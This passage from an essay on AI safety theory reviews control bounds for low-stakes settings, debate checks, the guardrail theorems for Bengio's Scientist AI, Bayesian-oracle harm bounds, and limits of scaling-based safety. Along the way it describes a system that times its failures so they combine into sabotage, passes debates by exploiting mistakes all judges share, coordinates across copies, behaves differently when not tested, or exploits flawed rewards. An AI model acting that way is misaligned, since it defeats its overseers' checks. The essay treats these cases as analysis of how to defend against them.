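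Sabotage might also require several failures in the same run, say five. If a run consists of 100,000 actions, a billion actions make 10,000 runs, with an average of 0.1 failures each. If failures are random, the chance that any run contains five is about one in 1,300, and even then the five mistakes would rarely form a coherent plan. A system that chose when to fail could group the same 1,000 failures into fives and sabotage 200 runs.

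UK AISI points out that standard learning theory treats failures as random draws from the data. The theorems bound the average error, not how errors are distributed, so they hold whether or not failures are random. Testing has the same limitation. A run of 4.6 million outputs without a failure would show with 99% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million, but only for inputs like those in the test, and only if the system behaves the same way when it is not being tested.

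Buhl and colleagues respond by assuming the worst about every error and then arguing that the company's set-up can tolerate the few that remain. This is why they restrict the case to *low-stakes* settings, where no small number of decisions can do much damage. There, the company can correct the system by continuing to train it during use. If ρ is the most that one decision can cost, k the number of decisions between updates, and T the total number of decisions, they suggest that the total loss compared with an aligned system could be at most of the order of

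ρk√T + ρεT.

Suppose the unstated constant is 1, k is 100 and T is a billion. The first term then allows a loss equal to about 3.2 million of the worst possible errors, while the second allows 1,000. For these values, the delay in retraining weakens the guarantee far more than the residual error rate does. The average loss per decision would still be only 0.3% of ρ. But if a single decision could cause a catastrophe, ρ would be so large that the bound would not be reassuring at any realistic T, for the same reason that traps defeat ordinary regret bounds.

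The company would also check each finished report with several debates and use it only if it passed all of them. If a false report had a 10% chance of passing each debate, and the debates were independent, it would have a one in 100,000 chance of passing five. But if it exploited a mistake that all the judges share, it could pass every time. Runs need to be isolated from each other for a similar reason. Resetting the data centre is supposed to stop the system from spreading one act of sabotage over many runs, but copies of the same system might coordinate without communicating because they reason alike.

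### Safety in the limit and at every training step

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has proposed a system called Scientist AI, which would predict what will happen without pursuing any goals. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) prove one theorem about its safety in the limit and another about its safety at every step of training.

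A separate program relabels the text before the predictor learns from it. The program records a web page that claims X as the fact that a certain author claimed X, and the predictor estimates separately whether X is true. The predictor's target is the *posterior* P, the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives for a fixed prior and a fixed set of data. Training may reward the predictor for coming closer to P, but never for the effects of its answers on the world.

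A guardrail then decides which answers to release. The predictor estimates the probability of a specified harm if the system releases an answer and if it withholds the answer, and the guardrail compares the two using *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the odds. If releasing an answer would raise the probability of harm from 0.1% to 1%, the log-odds would rise by 2.3, and a guardrail with a threshold of 1 would withhold the answer.

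Let a(Q) be the rise in the log-odds of harm from using a predictor Q behind this guardrail over its whole period of use, compared with a system that never answers. Q is *dangerous* if a(Q) exceeds a limit A that the designers choose. If Qₜ is the predictor after t steps of training, the limit theorem in the appendix is

lim a(Qₜ) = a(P) ≤ A as t → ∞.

One of the theorem's two premises is that the predictor converges to the posterior. Bengio and colleagues assume this convergence without proving it, and they state no rate for it. The premise allows the predictor to make errors on some of the questions asked in use, provided that the share of such questions tends to zero. The data stay fixed while computing power grows.

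The other premise is that an ideal predictor would be safe behind the guardrail (a(P) ≤ A). Checking each answer separately doesn't guarantee this. If each of 1,000 answers raises the log-odds of harm by 0.01, a guardrail with a threshold of 0.05 would release them all. If the increases add up, an initial probability of harm of one in a million would rise to 2.2%.

The limit theorem leaves open whether training might pass through dangerous predictors on the way, and developers always stop at a finite step. The main theorem is meant to close this gap. It sorts all possible predictors into bands according to their *loss*, the measure of error that training reduces. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band at the start, when the network's weights are random. Let C be the largest factor by which training ever multiplies the dangerous share within a band. Then, at every step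 t,

probability that Qₜ is dangerous ≤ C · R.

For example, if at most one predictor in 10²⁰ is dangerous in any band, and training multiplies that share by at most a million, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most 10⁻¹⁴. This is because the dangerous share within each band after training is at most C · R, the product of the two bounds, so the average over all bands cannot be higher.

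### Testing the extra assumption

The main theorem assumes that some finite C exists, which is a very weak condition. If there are finitely many bands, and training never produces a predictor that was impossible at the start, then 1 divided by the smallest non-zero dangerous share always works as C. But with that choice C · R is at least 1, so the bound is vacuous. The theorem is informative only if C and R are small enough, and neither is known.

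Bengio and colleagues argue that C should be small because training receives no signal about the consequences of the predictor's answers. Training therefore does not directly favour dangerous predictors over harmless ones with the same loss. It could favour them only if danger were accidentally linked to something that does affect training, such as the shape of the error surface. They express this lack of signal as a symmetry, in which swapping two futures that the prior treats as equally likely must not affect training. In their example, a number moves left or right at random and the predictor's forecasts influence its direction. A predictor with this symmetry cannot steer the number towards +5 from both sides, because it would have to steer equally towards −5. It can still steer towards zero, which stays in place when left and right are swapped.

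They expect R to be small because serious harm takes many errors that fit together. In their example, the predictor guards a mental-health chatbot that could gradually damage its users. Suppose the harm requires the predictor to miss 100 dangerous messages for each of 100 users, and that 1% of the predictors in a band make any given one of these errors. If the errors were independent, the share that makes all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They call this figure illustrative and point out that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

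But the estimate depends almost entirely on the errors being independent. Suppose one predictor in a million has a single defect that makes it miss every message of this type. Then R is at least 10⁻⁶, however many messages and users the harm requires. Networks often make errors of this kind, since the same weights produce all their answers.

Such a defect can be as simple as a predictor that gives the same probability of harm whatever the chatbot writes. The predicted harm would be the same whether a message was released or withheld, so the guardrail would let everything through. Many untrained networks may behave almost like this. If the chatbot was prone to do harm, most predictors in the highest-loss band could then count as dangerous, and R would be close to 1 because it is taken from the worst band. A refined theorem in the appendix avoids this problem by weighting each band by the chance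 that training is currently in it, so useless untrained predictors stop mattering once training has moved on to lower losses.

The refined theorem also replaces the assumption of independence with a geometric one. If errors are equally likely to point in any of a million directions, and 10,000 of these matter for the harm, those directions account for 1% of the total squared error on average. The chance that they account for 2% or more is below 10⁻⁸⁴⁰. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this protection can fail if the harmful errors lie along directions in which the loss hardly changes, because training and random initialisation can both leave many predictors with errors in those directions.

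One proposed test is to train many predictors from different random starts and search narrow bands for dangerous ones. Another is to check whether gradients or other quantities that guide training differ between dangerous and harmless predictors with the same loss. If they do, C may be large. These tests can refute the assumption but not confirm it at the level the argument needs. Finding no dangerous predictor among a million trained ones would show, with 99% confidence, that the rate is below about five in a million, a bound far above 10⁻¹⁴.

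Readers who reject the assumption about C can fall back on the limit theorem, as the paper says, but they then lose the guarantee for every predictor anybody could actually use. Both theorems also measure harm by the posterior P, not by what would really happen. If the data contain no sign of a certain danger, a predictor could match P perfectly, pass the guardrail and still cause that harm.

### Bounds for an ideal Bayesian guardrail

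An earlier paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), instead bounds the true probability of harm. It considers a guardrail that is given the exact posterior probability of every theory of the world on a list. One of the theories is true, but the guardrail isn't told which. For each proposed action, it searches for a theory that is both plausible and pessimistic, and blocks the action if the probability of harm under that theory is too high.

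Their first bound covers independent observations from a fixed source. The guardrail picks the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. After some number N of observations, this theory never predicts less harm than the true one. The proof relies on the true theory eventually dominating the posterior and doesn't give a value for N, so a user cannot tell whether the guarantee applies yet.

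The second bound allows observations that depend on one another and holds at all times, with probability at least 1 − δ. In the proof, 1 divided by the posterior probability of the true theory behaves like a gambler's money in a game that doesn't favour the gambler. The gambler's chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20 is at most 1/20. So, with probability at least 95%, the true theory's posterior never falls below 5% of its prior.

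The guardrail keeps a list of every theory whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all more probable ones. If α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory never leaves the list. While it is on the list, the true probability of harm is no higher than the highest estimate from any listed theory.

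As with the pessimistic agent that defers to a mentor, the drawback is caution. With 1,024 equally likely theories and δ = 5%, α has to be below about 0.00005. If the prior of the true theory is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, α has to be below about 5 × 10⁻³⁰³, and the list can then include theories with hardly any support. For almost any action, at least one of them will probably predict a disaster.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in 10,000 short games. In each, an agent chose repeatedly among ten options, and the game ended in an explosion if a reward exceeded a certain level. The agent had to work out which of 1,024 possible settings determined the rewards. The bound was correct but guarantees much only when α is near zero. At those values there were few explosions, but the guardrail blocked almost every action and the agent earned little. With α near 1, explosions were frequent. Intermediate values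 did about as well as averaging the theories' predictions, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse.

The 2024 bounds concern real harm but require the exact posterior, which nobody can compute for a realistic list of theories. The 2026 theorem allows an imperfect predictor, but it concerns the posterior's estimate of harm rather than real harm, and it depends on two constants that nobody can calculate. Simply combining the two results would not give a guarantee for a real system.

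### Should theory study ideal limits?

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods which exploit more computing power eventually beat methods built on human expertise. *The Sweet Lesson* (2025) concludes that safety methods should also improve with computing power. For this to work, each method has to be safe in the ideal limit. *The Sweet Lesson* adopts Irving's division of labour, in which theorists study what happens with enough resources, and experimenters check whether training has converged and whether the theorists' assumptions are reasonable.

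Work on logical induction started from a list of desired properties. Developers now know roughly what kind of systems they are building, so theorists can study how the training methods in use behave in the limit. The essay recommends both approaches, in case growing resources suddenly bring real systems close to that limit.

The benefit is clearest when the limit itself is bad. If dishonesty is the best strategy in a debate game, better training will make the debaters more dishonest, and a theorist can discover this before anyone spends money on the training. The problem of obfuscated arguments, found in experiments with human debaters, led to a new protocol in this way.

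But a system that becomes safe as one resource grows can become unsafe as another grows. A commenter on the essay gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a *reward model* to predict people's ratings and then train a system to get high scores from it. If the reward model stays fixed, further training keeps raising the scores, but the quality that people actually want rises and then falls. Larger reward models reduce this gap. Increasing the system's training first therefore gives a different result from increasing the reward model along with it, though both use more computing power.

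More resources also don't remove every kind of human error. If judges err independently on 10% of questions, a majority vote of 101 judges is almost always right, but if they are all wrong about the same 10%, even a million judges will get those questions wrong. A debate that converged perfectly would then teach the system to give the answers that judges mistakenly prefer. UK AISI lists this among its open problems. Researchers could assume that judges are wrong on a small share of questions, without knowing which ones, rather than assume that human errors cancel out. They could then design a debate that reports uncertainty whenever errors on that share could reverse the answer. This weaker assumption still requires researchers to know roughly how large the share is.

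Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist, proved in 2025 that there are also limits on how efficiently people and AI systems can agree. In his model, a group of agents has to reach approximate agreement on a list of objectives. In the worst case, the amount they must communicate grows with the number of agents and objectives, no matter how rational they are or how much computing power they have. Like any worst-case result, this doesn't rule out easy special cases, and Nayebi gives procedures that reach agreement. He concludes that people should agree on a short list of priorities instead of trying to encode all human values.

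He also argues that a limited sample from a large enough set of situations will miss rare but very harmful ones, so some exploitation of a flawed reward is unavoidable. If a disastrous flaw shows up in one situation in a billion, a million random samples have only a 0.1% chance of revealing it. Oversight should therefore concentrate on the situations where errors would be worst. This agrees with the calculation about critical outputs, but people would have to recognise those situations beforehand.

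Irving and other researchers from the institute's alignment team have since founded a nonprofit called Resolution, first named Sequent, with Timaeus, a research group that applies singular learning theory to AI safety. Its founders doubt that the experimental programmes at AI companies can provide confidence before anyone trains a superintelligent system. They want to pursue several combinations of theory and experiment, and admit that all of them could fail. They also plan to automate much of the research and expect theory to help them choose which automated results to pursue, since in their view "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". However, the proofs for debate and the Scientist AI predictor rest on assumptions that still need evidence, such as honest exploration, accurate judges and a small C, and more proofs from the same assumptions would not supply it.
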